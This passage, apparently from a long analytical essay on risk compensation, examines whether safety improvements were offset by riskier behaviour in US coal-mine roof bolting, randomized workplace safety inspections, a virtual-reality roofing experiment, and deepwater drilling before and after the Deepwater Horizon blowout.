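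The national figures for 1955 suggest that thin bolting killed few people at that stage. Failures of bolted roof killed five miners that year, a small part of a national toll that was still in the hundreds at the start of the decade. Thomas was disappointed, however, because five deaths equalled the total for the previous seven years, although the use of bolts had grown by only a third.

Inadequate bolting mattered more later. In *The Road to Zero*, Mark (2024) reviewed the Bureau's reports on every fatal roof fall of 1968. Fifty-five of the falls, which killed 61 people, happened at mines with more than 15 employees. Twelve of the 55 were large collapses, and in 11 of them the bolts were too short, too weak or too few. After one collapse that killed three men, investigators found that the crew had trusted the bolts too much.

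The twelve collapses killed 18 of the 89 soft-coal miners who died in roof falls that year, so without them the national rate would have been about a fifth lower. By then 69 percent of output was bolted. Given the Bureau's ratio, the death rate should have been about 56 percent below the all-timber rate, but it had hardly changed since 1948. By this estimate, inadequate bolting explains a little over a third of the missing improvement. The share may be somewhat larger, because some of the other deaths also involved widely spaced bolts or rooms that were too wide.

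### What else made the mines dangerous

Thomas's own first explanation was that miners went beyond the last support. This was still the main way miners died in roof falls in 1968. Of the 55 fatal falls at larger mines that year, 32 involved what Mark calls blatant violations of well-known basic principles, and nearly all of those victims were under unsupported roof. Many were foremen or had decades of experience. This would count as risk compensation if bolts had made people bolder about going past the last support, but the habit was much older than bolts. In 1912 the Bureau was already telling miners not to load a car before putting up a prop. The share of deaths beyond the supports also seems to have been about the same in 1951, when most mines still used timber, as in 1968.

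His second explanation was that many mines had begun to bolt rock where the anchors could not grip properly. Whether this counts as compensation depends on what those mines would have done otherwise. A mine that replaced posts with bolts in the same bad rock had only bought a device that worked less well there. But bolts also kept some dangerous mines open. Zeigler No. 3 in Illinois, notorious for its roof, was about to close because it needed so much timber. After three months of bolting, its output per shift had risen by 37 percent and its accidents had fallen. The mine became safer, but its miners kept working under a roof that the company would otherwise have abandoned.

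People made the same argument much earlier about the miner's safety lamp, which Humphry Davy and George Stephenson invented separately in 1815. The lamp kept its flame from igniting firedamp, the methane in coal mines, so owners could work seams that had been too gassy. The colliery manager John Buddle told the House of Lords in 1829, in *Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee*, that the lamp had reduced explosions of the old kind, but that average loss of life was about the same as before because of the mines it had opened. A parliamentary committee reported in 1835 that accidents had increased. The historian Frank James (2015), in *Safety Underground*, agrees that the lamps opened deeper, gassier seams, but says that deaths per million tons in north-east England fell steeply after 1815. Both sides could be right, because output was growing, so deaths per ton could fall without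 total deaths falling. Some of the remaining danger also came from the early lamps themselves, which were unsafe in a strong draught or with a broken wire in the gauze. The lamp is good evidence that owners used a safety device to take on more hazardous work, but not that this left each miner no safer.

Machines are a more serious rival explanation for the rise in American deaths in the 1950s. The Bureau's 1951 study found that mechanical loading was considerably more dangerous than hand loading, even though foremen supervised it more closely. The noise kept miners from hearing the roof crack, and the loading machine's helper had to work under bare rock. *Safety Engineering At Alabama Coal Mines* (1957) describes new roof-control problems that came with larger equipment. The effects of bolts and machines are hard to separate, because bolts left the floor clear, which helped companies switch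 to faster haulage. Some of the added danger may therefore have come from companies using the bolts' protection to increase production. But machines already loaded nearly two thirds of underground coal before bolting spread, so a large part of this would have happened without bolts.

Coal companies were also short of money. The wartime boom was over, prices were falling, and oil, gas and strip mines were taking customers. The miners' union worked with the largest companies to raise wages, which sped up mechanization further. The federal safety law of 1952 was weak. Firms under this pressure might have economized on timber as readily as on bolts. When power stations brought steadier demand in the 1960s, the death rate fell back to its late-1940s level without any new law, which fits this explanation well. Mark himself thinks it unreasonable to blame bolting for the loss of safety in the 1950s.

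*Engineers Attack the “No. One Killer” in Coal Mining* (2016) suggests that only the larger mines used bolts and that small companies' growing share of employment hid the benefit, an explanation Mark's first history does not consider. The article also accepts that companies traded safety for productivity and needed time to learn how to use bolts properly. In 1968, mines with 15 or fewer employees accounted for 10 percent of the hours underground and 31 percent of the roof-fall deaths, so their roof-fall death rate was about four times that of larger mines.

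An example with invented shares suggests how much of the gain the growth of small mines could hide. Suppose that bolts cut the death rate at larger mines by 41 percent, that the rate at small mines stayed at four times the resulting rate, and that small mines' share of hours worked grew from 5 to 15 percent. The overall death rate would fall by only about 20 percent. Growth on that scale would hide roughly half of the gain but would not make the overall rate rise. Mark's history does not give death rates for 1948 and 1960 that separate large mines from small and bolted roof from timbered. Those figures would settle much of the argument.

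The bolts also created a new hazard. Drilling into a mine roof without water can fill the air with silica dust, which scars the lungs, at up to 200 times the recommended limit. Metal miners routinely drilled wet, but coal miners hated the mess and operators disliked the delay. The Bureau had allowed dry drilling in the first trials because it was more anxious to prove that bolts would hold. In 1957, nearly half of the 424 mines that used bolts relied on respirators alone against the dust. Roof-fall statistics leave out deaths from lung disease, so the bolts' full effect on miners' health was worse than those figures suggest, but this harm was a side effect of the drilling rather than a response to feeling safer.

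### After the Farmington explosion

On 20 November 1968, an explosion at Consolidation Coal's Farmington mine in West Virginia killed 78 miners. Congress responded with the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969. Every mine now needed a roof control plan, which the Bureau of Mines had to approve and its inspectors could enforce. Strict guidelines covered the length and spacing of bolts and the width of tunnels, and the Act banned work under unsupported roof unless temporary posts were in place.

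Within eight years the death rate from roof falls had dropped by at least two thirds. Mark, Pappas and Barczak, in *Current trends in reducing ground fall accidents in US coal mines*, put it at about 0.6 to 1.0 deaths per million hours from 1900 to 1968, and at about 0.15 by the end of those eight years. They regard the earlier rate as fairly constant, but it could have fallen by 40 percent within that range, so it is weak evidence that operators were holding risk at a fixed level. The sudden drop is much better evidence that they could have made the mines safer sooner. Mark and Barczak, in *The Impact of Ground Control Research on the Safety of Underground Coal Miners*, conclude that the drop came mainly from wider use of technology that mines already had.

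Operators began using more bolts before the government could make them. In 1970, inspectors in two of the Bureau's districts carried out only about a quarter of the inspections that the Act required. Yet between 1968 and 1973 the industry increased its use of bolts by about 40 percent, from 0.23 per ton of bolted coal to at least 0.32. One Alabama superintendent said that using longer bolts, and more of them, had raised his supply costs by a quarter. Kelly's operators had made the opposite choice twenty years earlier.

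*Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, a later study by Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, found a similar response to other disasters. In the second year after a disaster, mines in the same state had 11 percent lower productivity and 18 to 80 percent lower accident rates. So mines can trade output for safety, and a nearby disaster can change how much of each they choose. This supports Mark's idea of an accepted level of risk, although it does not show that mines return to the old level of risk when they get better equipment.

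Deaths probably fell after Farmington mainly because miners stopped walking under unsupported roof, a practice much older than roof bolts, rather than because mines installed more bolts. By 1975–76, according to Mark's later study, a miner's risk of dying in a blatant violation like this was about a fifth of what it had been in 1968, while the risk of dying when following the rules had halved. At larger mines in 1968, 58 percent of fatal roof falls involved blatant violations and 42 percent killed miners who were following the rules. If the changes in risk apply to those shares, roughly two thirds of the improvement came from fewer blatant violations.

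In 2002 Mark was pessimistic about further inventions. Death rates seemed to have levelled off again, and new types of bolt were having little overall effect. The next two decades went better than he expected. Since 1988, federal rules had required machines that held up the roof while miners installed bolts, so miners no longer had to set temporary posts by hand. Then flexible cable bolts, which can be much longer than the tunnel is high, spread quickly. Mines used about one million in 2005 and more than four million in 2013, while large roof falls dropped by 70 percent and coal production hardly changed. In 2016, for the first time on record, no miner died in a roof fall in an American soft-coal mine, and there were no such deaths in 2018, 2019 or 2020. Operators clearly did not offset all of these gains, but by then they were working under plans that set how many bolts they had to install.

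Remote controls, introduced in the late 1970s, did lead miners back into danger. They let the operator of a cutting machine leave his protective cab, and companies used them to make 40-foot cuts, twice the standard depth. Mines that did this seem at first to have had more deaths beyond the last row of bolts. By the late 1990s their record was no worse than that of other mines, and many roof control plans required operators to stay two rows back. In 2021, the first fatal roof fall in more than three years killed a man who was running his machine by remote control while standing four feet past the last bolts in an unapproved 60-foot cut.

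## Government safety inspections of American workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), created under a 1970 law, oversees most American workplaces other than mines. Its inspectors usually arrive unannounced, look for hazards such as unguarded machines, and make employers fix what they find. In 1979 an economist predicted that workers would offset part of the benefit, and that very heavy fines might leave them less safe. His prediction is easier to test than the claims about roof bolts, because for some years OSHA and its Californian counterpart picked some of the workplaces they inspected at random.

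### Viscusi's prediction

Viscusi (1979), in *The Impact of Occupational Safety and Health Regulation*, argued that the threat of a fine leads employers to invest more in safe working conditions, and that workers then take less care themselves. The reasoning is similar to Peltzman's about drivers. Being careful requires time and effort, and it prevents fewer injuries when, for example, a saw already has a guard.

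Viscusi expected the employer's investment to outweigh the workers' carelessness when fines were low or moderate, which would put the offset share below 1. Very severe fines might push the share above 1. In this theory, individual workers compensate, not their managers.

Viscusi looked at industry data for 1972 to 1975 and found no significant effect of OSHA on injuries or on firms' investment in safety. He thought OSHA's fines were too small to give employers a reason to act. If employers had not made their workplaces safer, workers had nothing to offset, so the finding is not evidence of a full offset. His later re-test, *The Impact of Occupational Safety and Health Regulation, 1973-1983*, found a modest reduction in injuries serious enough to make workers miss work, but no consistent effect on other measures.

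### Inspections by lottery

Studies like these have trouble isolating the effect of inspections on injuries. Inspectors often visit a workplace because it has just had an accident or a complaint, so inspected workplaces look dangerous. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, whether or not anyone inspects. And inspectors often find that a firm has kept poor records, so a visit can raise the number of injuries the firm reports. After OSHA imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few large plants for bad record-keeping in the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

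*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) avoided most of these problems. Between 1996 and 2006, California's regulator randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. The study compared 409 of them with 409 similar firms that the regulator had not selected, all with a single site and at least ten employees. To get around the record-keeping problem, the researchers measured injuries using claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees, instead of the injury logs that inspectors check.

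Levine (2012) testified to Congress that injuries at inspected firms fell by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent, compared with the firms that inspectors had not visited. The fall in injuries appeared to last at least five years, the longest period the study covered.

The firms did not achieve this by employing fewer people. The estimated effects were a 2.7 percent rise in employment (95 percent confidence interval −0.5 to 5.8) and a 0.5 percent rise in payroll (−2 to 3). By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected firms had closed, against 5.6 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The estimated effect on sales was close to zero, but the interval ran from −8.4 to 8.8 percent, so the study could have missed a substantial loss of business, or a gain from firms using safer equipment to produce more.

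The regulator chose the firms at random, so the fall in injuries can't be explained by inspectors picking firms that had just had a bad year or whose managers already cared more about safety. The estimate also includes the effects of how workers and managers responded to the inspection. If they had offset the whole gain, injuries would not have fallen.

The comparison was less strict than in a clinical trial. According to a Department of Labor review of the study, the researchers did not have the list from which the regulator randomly chose firms to inspect, so they had to find matching firms themselves. Inspectors might have selected some of those firms but then skipped them. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a serious bias less likely, but the department rated the causal evidence as moderate rather than high.

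The study also cannot show what share of the safety gain was offset, because nobody had forecast how many injuries the inspections should prevent. If the repairs could have prevented 10 percent of injuries, people offset about 6 percent of the gain. If they could have prevented 15 percent, people offset more than a third of it. The study is good evidence against a full offset, but it does not rule out a sizeable partial one.

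### Larger studies and how long the effect lasts

A federal programme provided a stricter test. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA listed workplaces with very high injury rates, and when a local office could not inspect everything on its list, software picked some at random. This time the researchers had the lists. According to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the study, the sample covered 13,251 workplaces, more than half of them in manufacturing. In the researchers' pre-specified analysis, workplaces randomly selected for inspection had 3 percent fewer serious injuries over four years, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The researchers again found no significant effects on business.

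In the published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate a larger effect, with each inspection preventing 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 percent. Part of the difference arises because the lottery did not fully determine which workplaces were inspected. In the appendix, Johnson and colleagues show that after three years inspectors had visited 78 percent of the selected workplaces and 24 percent of the others. Dividing the 3 percent by the gap between those shares gives an effect of nearly 6 percent per inspection. The rest of the difference must come from other differences between the analyses, such as the longer period. The true effect of an inspection is probably a single-digit percentage reduction in injuries.

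Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, used the same programme to compare workplaces whose injury rates were just high enough to put them on OSHA's priority list with workplaces just below the cutoff. An inspection reduced cases in which a worker missed days or had to change duties by 1.6 per 100 full-time workers, or about 20 percent. The result is fragile, because they found only a small and insignificant effect when they used one year's data, as an earlier report had. The later journal version found the improvement only in the year after the inspection cycle.

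If injuries fall after an inspection and then climb back, workers may have got used to the new guards and become careless, which would be risk compensation. Or managers may have let maintenance slip over time, which would be closer to drift. None of these studies recorded what people did inside the workplace, so they cannot distinguish the two. The two lottery studies found reductions over five years, which makes a complete return to the old injury rate unlikely.

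A company could also move its most dangerous work to a plant that inspectors had not visited. Injuries would then fall at the inspected plant, but workers at the other plant would face more risk. The Californian firms had only one site each, so they could not have moved work between their own plants. Companies with several plants in the federal programme could have, and injury counts from the inspected plants alone would not show it.

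Some firms voluntarily adopt safety procedures and pay an outside body to certify them. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, studied American workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, an international standard for managing health and safety. Certified workplaces were already safer than comparable ones before certification. After accounting for this by matching workplaces and comparing changes over time, the study estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20 percent. This is weaker evidence than random selection would provide, because a firm that seeks certification may be about to improve anyway. But it is still evidence against the idea that firms take more risks once they have a new safety system.

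### Whether neglect pays

If safety costs money, firms have a reason to let improvements lapse after an inspection. *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Pagell et al., 2020) followed more than 100,000 organizations in Oregon over 25 years. Those that provided a safe workplace were significantly less likely to survive, and the firms with the best prospects gained most from not providing one. According to the journal's press release, *Safe work protocols can increase the likelihood the business will fail* (2020), the study also found that inspections improved safety only in the short term.

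One of its researchers, Anthony Veltri, explained the link by saying that a firm with less slack is more productive but has more accidents. That is plausible, but other explanations also fit. A firm that lasts longer has more years in which someone can get hurt, and a firm with a full order book is likely to have both more accidents and better prospects. According to Oregon State University's press release, *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds* (2020), the data could not show why firms with injury claims survived longer. The Californian study is better designed to test what happens when a regulator forces a firm to become safer, and it found no sign that this drove firms out of business.

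The two results may both be right, because only some safety measures pay for themselves. In *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, Watson (2025) compared plants that OSHA fined after a first surprise inspection with similar plants that it inspected but did not fine. Plants with fines below $100 per worker were less likely to close in a given year, by about half a percentage point from a usual rate of about 1 percent. Plants with higher fines were about 70 percent more likely to close. However, the effect of low fines was only marginally significant, and the average effect of high fines was not statistically significant.

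Watson suggests that managers often do not know which repairs would save them money. Protecting workers from lead may require little more than washing contaminated clothes, and the average fine for lead violations is $12 per worker. Protecting them from methylene chloride, a solvent, requires expensive air filtration, and the average fine is $6,500 per worker. If a manager starts washing clothes because of an inspection and finds that it saves money, he has no reason to stop. He has more to gain from switching off the air filters, but OSHA's penalties for repeat violations are about ten times those for first violations.

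These penalties limit what the inspection studies can show about whether organizations offset safety gains. A driver with better brakes is free to speed up, but a manager ordered to install a machine guard cannot legally remove it. The law therefore blocked the most direct way to offset the gain, much as it did in coal mines after 1969, although the manager could still have run the guarded machine faster.

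The studies also do not test Viscusi's warning about very severe fines. Watson puts the average OSHA fine at about $5,000 and the 90th percentile at only about $15,000. Viscusi expected fines to make workers safer on balance if they were not too severe, so the fall in injuries is consistent with his theory. Watson also cites earlier research in which inspections with higher fines were associated with larger safety improvements, so there is no sign yet that actual fines are high enough to do harm.

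### Roofers with guardrails and harnesses

Some direct experimental evidence supports the workers' side of Viscusi's argument. Sogand Hasanzadeh, Jesus de la Garza and Scott Geller asked people to install asphalt shingles on a real roof section with a 27-degree slope, while virtual reality made it seem 20 feet above the ground. Each participant worked under three levels of protection, according to Clemson News' *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave*. When the researchers added guardrails and a fall-arrest system, which catches a roofer who slips, participants stepped closer to the edge, leaned over it and spent longer in positions where they could fall. De la Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) report that risk-taking rose by as much as 55 percent.

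The participants were not professional roofers. The original paper "used students as unskilled roofing workers", as quoted in Roofing Contractor's *Roofers Take More Risks When Using Additional Safety Gear*. The students also knew that they could not really fall 20 feet. Experienced roofers facing a real drop might respond less, or they might respond more after wearing a harness every day for a year.

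Even if real roofers behaved the same way, they would probably still be much safer with the equipment. If it prevented 90 percent of the injuries that a given amount of risk-taking would otherwise cause, and risk-taking rose by the full 55 percent, injuries would fall to 1.55 × 0.1, or about 16 percent of their original level. That is a reduction of about 84 percent instead of the expected 90 percent, so the offset share is only about 0.06. Roofers would cancel the whole benefit only if the equipment prevented no more than about 35 percent of injuries at the original level of risk-taking.

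Workers can compensate noticeably while their firm still becomes safer. The 55 percent describes a change in behaviour, while the 9.4 percent in California describes a change in injuries after everyone had responded. A firm can also limit how much its workers compensate, for instance by putting the guardrail where nobody can lean over it. The roofers may have compensated more than most workers would, because they could see and feel their protection and were free to choose where to stand.

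### What injury counts miss

Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that firms might hide injuries after an inspection in the hope of avoiding another, which would make inspections look more effective than they are. They chose injuries that led to missed workdays as their main measure, partly because employers report serious injuries more reliably. The Californian study used compensation claims, which are less prone to this problem but also miss many injuries. Levine cites research showing that most workers with occupational repetitive-strain injuries never file a claim.

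Total counts can also hide a change in severity. The National Academy of Construction's *Risk Tolerance in Safety* (2025), which de la Garza co-wrote, reports that recorded injury rates in construction have fallen steadily over the past decade, but death rates have not. It suggests risk compensation as a compelling explanation. Under-reporting would explain the difference at least as well, because a firm can leave a cut hand out of its records much more easily than a death. Fatal accidents may also have different causes from minor ones, so measures that prevent cuts and sprains may not prevent falls from height.

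In California, by contrast, inspections reduced the cost of injuries by a larger percentage than the number of injuries. The average injury therefore cost about 18 percent less, so the inspected firms do not seem to have reduced small accidents while making large ones worse.

That comparison covers only accidents common enough to appear in the data. The 409 inspected firms, followed for five years each, provide about 2,000 firm-years. If a plant of this kind has a major explosion once in 10,000 years, the expected number in the whole group is 0.2, and doubling the danger would raise it only to 0.4, a change no statistical test could detect. Industries where the main danger is a rare catastrophe therefore need other evidence, since an offshore drilling rig can have a very low injury rate right up to a blowout.

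## Deepwater drilling before and after the Deepwater Horizon blowout

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, lost control of the Macondo well. Gas shot up to the rig and exploded, killing 11 men. The rig sank two days later, and nearly five million barrels of oil escaped into the sea. The blowout preventer, a 400-ton safety device on the seabed, should have sealed the well but did not. Within weeks, commentators suggested that companies had taken more risk because they had blowout preventers.

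Schedule pressure, poor communication and misplaced faith in the well's cement explain the decisions at Macondo better than faith in the blowout preventer does, although oil companies and regulators trusted blowout preventers far too much. Since 2010, companies have moved into deeper water and higher pressures under stricter safety rules. That could be risk compensation, but they would probably have done most of it without the stricter rules.

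### What a preventer does

Oil and gas deep underground are under high pressure. Drillers hold them back with mud, a heavy fluid whose weight presses down on the bottom of the well. If the mud is too light, oil and gas flow into the well, which drillers call a kick. If it is too heavy, it cracks the rock and leaks away. Crews also line the well with steel casing and pump cement around the casing. A blowout happens when these defences fail and oil and gas escape uncontrolled. Gas at Macondo could expand more than a hundredfold between the seabed and the rig, so the crew had to catch a kick early (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*).

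The preventer is a stack of valves on top of the well, some of which close around the drill pipe. The last resort is the blind shear ram, a pair of steel blades that cut the pipe and seal the well. The crew can trigger it from the rig, and it should also close by itself if the rig loses its connection to the seabed.

Brooks (2010), in *Drilling for Certainty*, a New York Times column, argued that the illusion of safety had encouraged the crew to behave more recklessly. He wrote that an official from Transocean, which owned the rig, had apparently tried to end a debate about safety by reminding everyone that the blowout preventer would save them. Roberto (2010), in *Blowout Preventers, BP, and Compensatory Behavior*, suggested that preventers might have made some companies comfortable with extra risk. He based this on the study of Munich taxis with anti-lock brakes rather than on BP's conduct.

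Nobody can calculate an offset share for blowout preventers. The company now called Cameron invented them in 1922, long before anyone drilled in deep water, so there is no earlier period of deepwater drilling for comparison. Preventers may have raised exposure by helping to make such drilling possible, much as the safety lamp let mine owners work gassier seams, but this does not show whether they made BP careless.

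### Misplaced trust

The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) describes how officials and many industry leaders wrongly trusted blowout preventers to be fail-safe. Engineers had warned them that preventers could fail. In 2002, West Engineering Services reported to the government that five of seven preventers had cut drill pipe and sealed in workshop tests, but that only three of six would have succeeded under the extra pressure of deep water. The sample was tiny, but West's second study, in 2004, was no more encouraging. Deeper wells needed larger and stronger pipe, which was harder to cut, and only half of the operators taking on new rigs had asked for a cutting test. Roger McCarthy, a member of the committee that investigated Macondo, said in Oil & Gas Journal's *Final Macondo report calls for 'system safety' approach*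 that such warnings had not led to any minimum performance standard.

A 2009 study by Det Norske Veritas, a risk consultancy, put the reliability of blowout preventers at 99 percent, but it based this on the share of time they were out of service, which is little guide to whether they could stop a blowout. The same study gave a preventer with two blind shear rams only about a 70 percent chance of sealing a well, and the Deepwater Horizon's preventer had just one such ram.

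Overestimating a safety device makes risk compensation much more dangerous. Suppose a company believes its blowout preventer will stop 99 percent of serious kicks, so it accepts ten times as many of them. It expects a tenth as many blowouts (10 × 0.01) as it would have had with no preventer and no extra kicks. If the preventer stops only half of the kicks, the company will have five times as many blowouts (10 × 0.5). These numbers are invented, and crews can often control a kick without cutting the pipe, but a company could unintentionally offset a safety gain several times over in this way.

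A company deliberately counting on the preventer would also have had good reason to look after it. In March 2010, the Deepwater Horizon's crew pulled drill pipe with about 48 thick joints through one of the preventer's closed rubber seals, which often damages such seals. Less than a week before the blowout, BP told Transocean that it wanted to postpone maintenance on this seal and the one below it. BP's managers may have taken the preventer for granted, or they may have wanted to save time. Neither explanation suggests that they were carefully using up a safety margin they thought the preventer gave them.

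### The decisions at Macondo

BP's engineers did respect some safety margins. On 9 April, drilling mud began leaking into cracked rock at about 18,200 feet. The engineers calculated that drilling much deeper might crack the rock again, so they gave up their target of 20,200 feet and stopped at 18,360.

The engineers then planned the cement job mainly to avoid another leak. Before pumping the cement, the crew circulated about 350 barrels of mud to clean the well, instead of the 2,760 needed for a full circulation. They also pumped the cement slowly and used little of it. These precautions against a leak made a bad cement job more likely.

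The National Commission lists nine decisions that increased risk when a safer alternative was available. Seven saved time, and it was unclear whether the other two did. None seems to have gone through a full risk analysis.

| Decision | What best explains it |
| --- | --- |
| Using 6 centralizers, which hold the casing in the middle of the well, instead of 21 | Fear that the extra ones would come loose and jam; fitting them would also have taken ten hours |
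| Pumping the cement without waiting for its stability test | Schedule, and ignorance at BP, because its contractor Halliburton apparently did not pass on an earlier failed test |
| Sending home the technicians who could have checked the cement | Schedule, and too much trust in indirect signs that the job had gone well |
| Separating mud from seawater with leftover chemicals | Avoiding the need to dispose of them on shore as hazardous waste |
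| Removing the mud above the preventer before adding a second cement plug | Unclear; reliance on the preventer is possible |
| Placing that plug unusually deep, in seawater | A wish to protect another piece of equipment and to keep mud out of the cement |
| Adding no other barrier | Schedule; reliance on the preventer is possible |
| Accepting a pressure test that the well had failed | Error and lack of training |
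| Doing other jobs while seawater replaced the mud, and bypassing the tanks used to measure its flow | Schedule, and perhaps failure to see that this could hide a kick |

BP most plausibly relied on the preventer when it left out other barriers. Replacing heavy mud with seawater removed much of the weight holding the oil and gas down. Without a second plug, the only defences left were the cement at the bottom of the well and a preventer that someone would have to close in time. The Commission could not find a clear reason for the decision and does not report anyone citing the preventer, though an engineer who trusted it completely might have seen no problem.

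Brett Cocales, a BP engineer, accepted a greater risk of bad cement partly because he saw repairing it as another back-up. In an e-mail about the centralizers on 16 April, he said the team would "probably be fine" with six, and that he would rather have to repair the cement than get the casing stuck. But BP could repair a fault only if someone found it, and four days later the company sent home the technicians who could have looked for it.

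That left a single test of the cement. On the evening of 20 April, the crew lowered the pressure in the well to see whether anything would flow in. They released the pressure in the drill pipe three times, and each time it built up again, finally reaching 1,400 pounds per square inch. Only a leak into the well could have caused this, but a Transocean supervisor blamed the weight of the mud above the preventer. The crew then repeated the test on another pipe, which the leftover chemicals may have blocked, saw no flow and declared the test a success. Neither BP nor Transocean had a procedure for interpreting the test or had formally trained anyone to do it, and the men seem to have assumed from the start that the cement had held.

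A near miss on another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, had shown that passing such a test can make a crew less careful. The only barrier between the rig and the gas had passed its test, but it failed on 23 December 2009 while the crew was replacing mud with seawater. The crew closed the well just in time. Transocean later said in a presentation that the successful test had "blinkered" people's perception of the risk. This near miss is better evidence of risk compensation than anything about the blowout preventer, although the crew was falsely confident in a barrier that was about to fail. Neither the presentation nor a later warning reached the crew of the Deepwater Horizon.

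The preventer was also poorly suited to becoming the normal control the way the automatic cut-off had on the overfilled tank. Someone usually has to notice a kick and close the preventer, so a crew that relied on it would still have had to watch the well. The Deepwater Horizon's crew noticed an odd difference in pressure at about 9:30 p.m., but they did not close the preventer until mud poured onto the rig about ten minutes later. By then gas was already above the preventer. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council concluded that even a working blind shear ram would probably not have prevented the explosions, though it could have greatly reduced the spill.

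Brooks's story about the Transocean official is the most direct evidence for his theory, but it is second-hand. In addition, people on shore made seven of the nine decisions, so a remark made on the rig could explain only a small part of what went wrong.

Cost and schedule pressure fits more of the decisions, but the Commission could not say whether anyone knowingly chose a riskier option to save money. In *Deepwater Drilling*, the economists Cohen, Gottlieb and colleagues (2011) suggest two further reasons why a drilling company might spend too little on safety: it may not have to pay for all the damage a spill causes, and its managers' interests may differ from its shareholders'. The first is moral hazard, which would encourage risky drilling even if preventers did not exist. BP's costs from the spill had reached $65.8 billion by the end of 2017, but its managers in April 2010 may not have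 imagined a bill that large.

### Seven years without a serious injury

When the well blew out, the Deepwater Horizon had gone seven years without an accident that kept anyone off work. The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) notes that the companies involved had strong and very successful programmes to prevent ordinary injuries, but paid too little attention to major accidents.

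Gloves, handrails and lifting rules don't stop gas from leaking past bad cement, and a badly cemented well may hurt nobody until it blows out. If a good injury record led managers to become less careful about wells, this would be closer to drift than to risk compensation.

### Deeper wells after the reforms

The years after 2010 are a good period in which to look for evidence that safety improvements lead drilling companies to take more risk, because many rules changed at once. The National Academies consider the most important reform to be requiring companies to have safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and controlling hazards. These systems had been voluntary, and outside auditors now have to check them. The industry also created two organizations that keep equipment ready to cap a well that has blown out.

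In 2016, the new regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), issued a well control rule that required more capable blowout preventers, a minimum safety margin during drilling and, in some cases, monitoring from shore. BSEE loosened the rule in 2019, allowing more exemptions from the fixed margin and from monitoring. It proposed further revisions in 2022 and adopted a final version in 2023.

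The loosening does not seem to have been a response to safer equipment. According to *When All Hell Breaks Loose* (2018), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, the government said it wanted to increase energy production and reduce unnecessary burdens. It expected to save the industry more than $900 million over ten years. A smaller change in 2018 fits risk compensation better. BSEE dropped some visual inspections of production equipment because testing technology had improved. It used a safety gain to save effort, although this may not have made anyone less safe.

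Meanwhile, companies were drilling in deeper water. An Associated Press analysis, published in Insurance Journal as *5 Years After Gulf Oil Spill*, found that wells started after 2010 were in water 40 percent deeper on average than those started in the previous five years. The number of deepwater rigs rose from 35 at the time of the blowout to 48 in March 2015.

The average water depth of wells can rise even if nobody drills more deep wells. Suppose companies drill 80 wells a year in 200 feet of water and 20 in 4,000 feet, for an average depth of 960 feet. If they cut the shallow wells to 46 and still drill the 20 deep ones, the average rises by about 41 percent. The growing number of deepwater rigs in the Gulf suggests that a decline in shallow drilling doesn't fully explain the increase there, but it may explain a large part of it.

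Deeper water does seem to lead to more accidents. Muehlenbachs, Cohen and Gerarden (2013), in *The Impact of Water Depth on Safety and Environmental Performance in Offshore Oil and Gas Production*, studied company-reported incidents on production platforms in the Gulf between 1996 and 2010. After controlling for differences such as age and output, they found that for an average platform, each extra 100 feet of water raised the probability of an incident by 8.5 percent. If, hypothetically, the average depth rose from 1,000 to 1,400 feet, an incident would become about 39 percent more likely. Reforms would then have to cut the risk at any given depth by 28 percent to keep the average risk from rising.

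This figure is only a rough guide to blowouts. It comes from production platforms, not drilling rigs, and covers incidents much smaller than Macondo. It also can't hold over very large differences in depth. If it did, an extra 5,000 feet would make an incident about 59 times as likely.

Companies have also moved into higher-pressure reservoirs. Deepwater production equipment used to be limited to about 15,000 psi, which left some known reservoirs out of reach. In August 2024, Chevron began producing oil from one of them, Anchor, with equipment rated at 20,000 psi.

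A well's safety depends on the gap between the pressure that its equipment can withstand and the pressure the equipment encounters, so a higher pressure rating alone does not make a well safer. Chevron could have gained a wider margin by using the new equipment in a lower-pressure reservoir, but instead used it to reach oil it could not otherwise produce. This resembles a driver using better brakes to go faster. But the industry developed this equipment to reach such reservoirs, and nobody had promised that it would reduce accidents at existing wells. Because no reduction in harm was expected, Chevron's choice did not offset a safety gain.

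### Whether companies would have gone deeper anyway

The industry was moving into deeper water long before the reforms, and Macondo lay under almost a mile of water. Ken Arnold, a petroleum engineer who served on the committee that investigated the blowout, recalled that when he started work, people seriously wondered whether they could produce oil under 600 feet of water.

Companies had strong commercial reasons to continue drilling in deep water. Over 11 years, they decommissioned more than 1,800 shallow-water platforms that had stopped producing. The National Academies attribute the decline in low-output wells to economics and demand, not to safety policy. The new deep fields were expected to produce up to 300,000 barrels a day, and oil sold for around $100 a barrel for most of the period from 2011 to mid-2014. The Brazilian company Petrobras was also developing very deep fields in those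 years, and American safety rules are very unlikely to have been the reason.

Under the reforms, companies need access to capping equipment to get a permit for a deepwater well, so they had to pay for it to continue drilling. Having access helped them resume work that the disaster had interrupted, but this is not evidence that they drilled deeper than they would have without the disaster.

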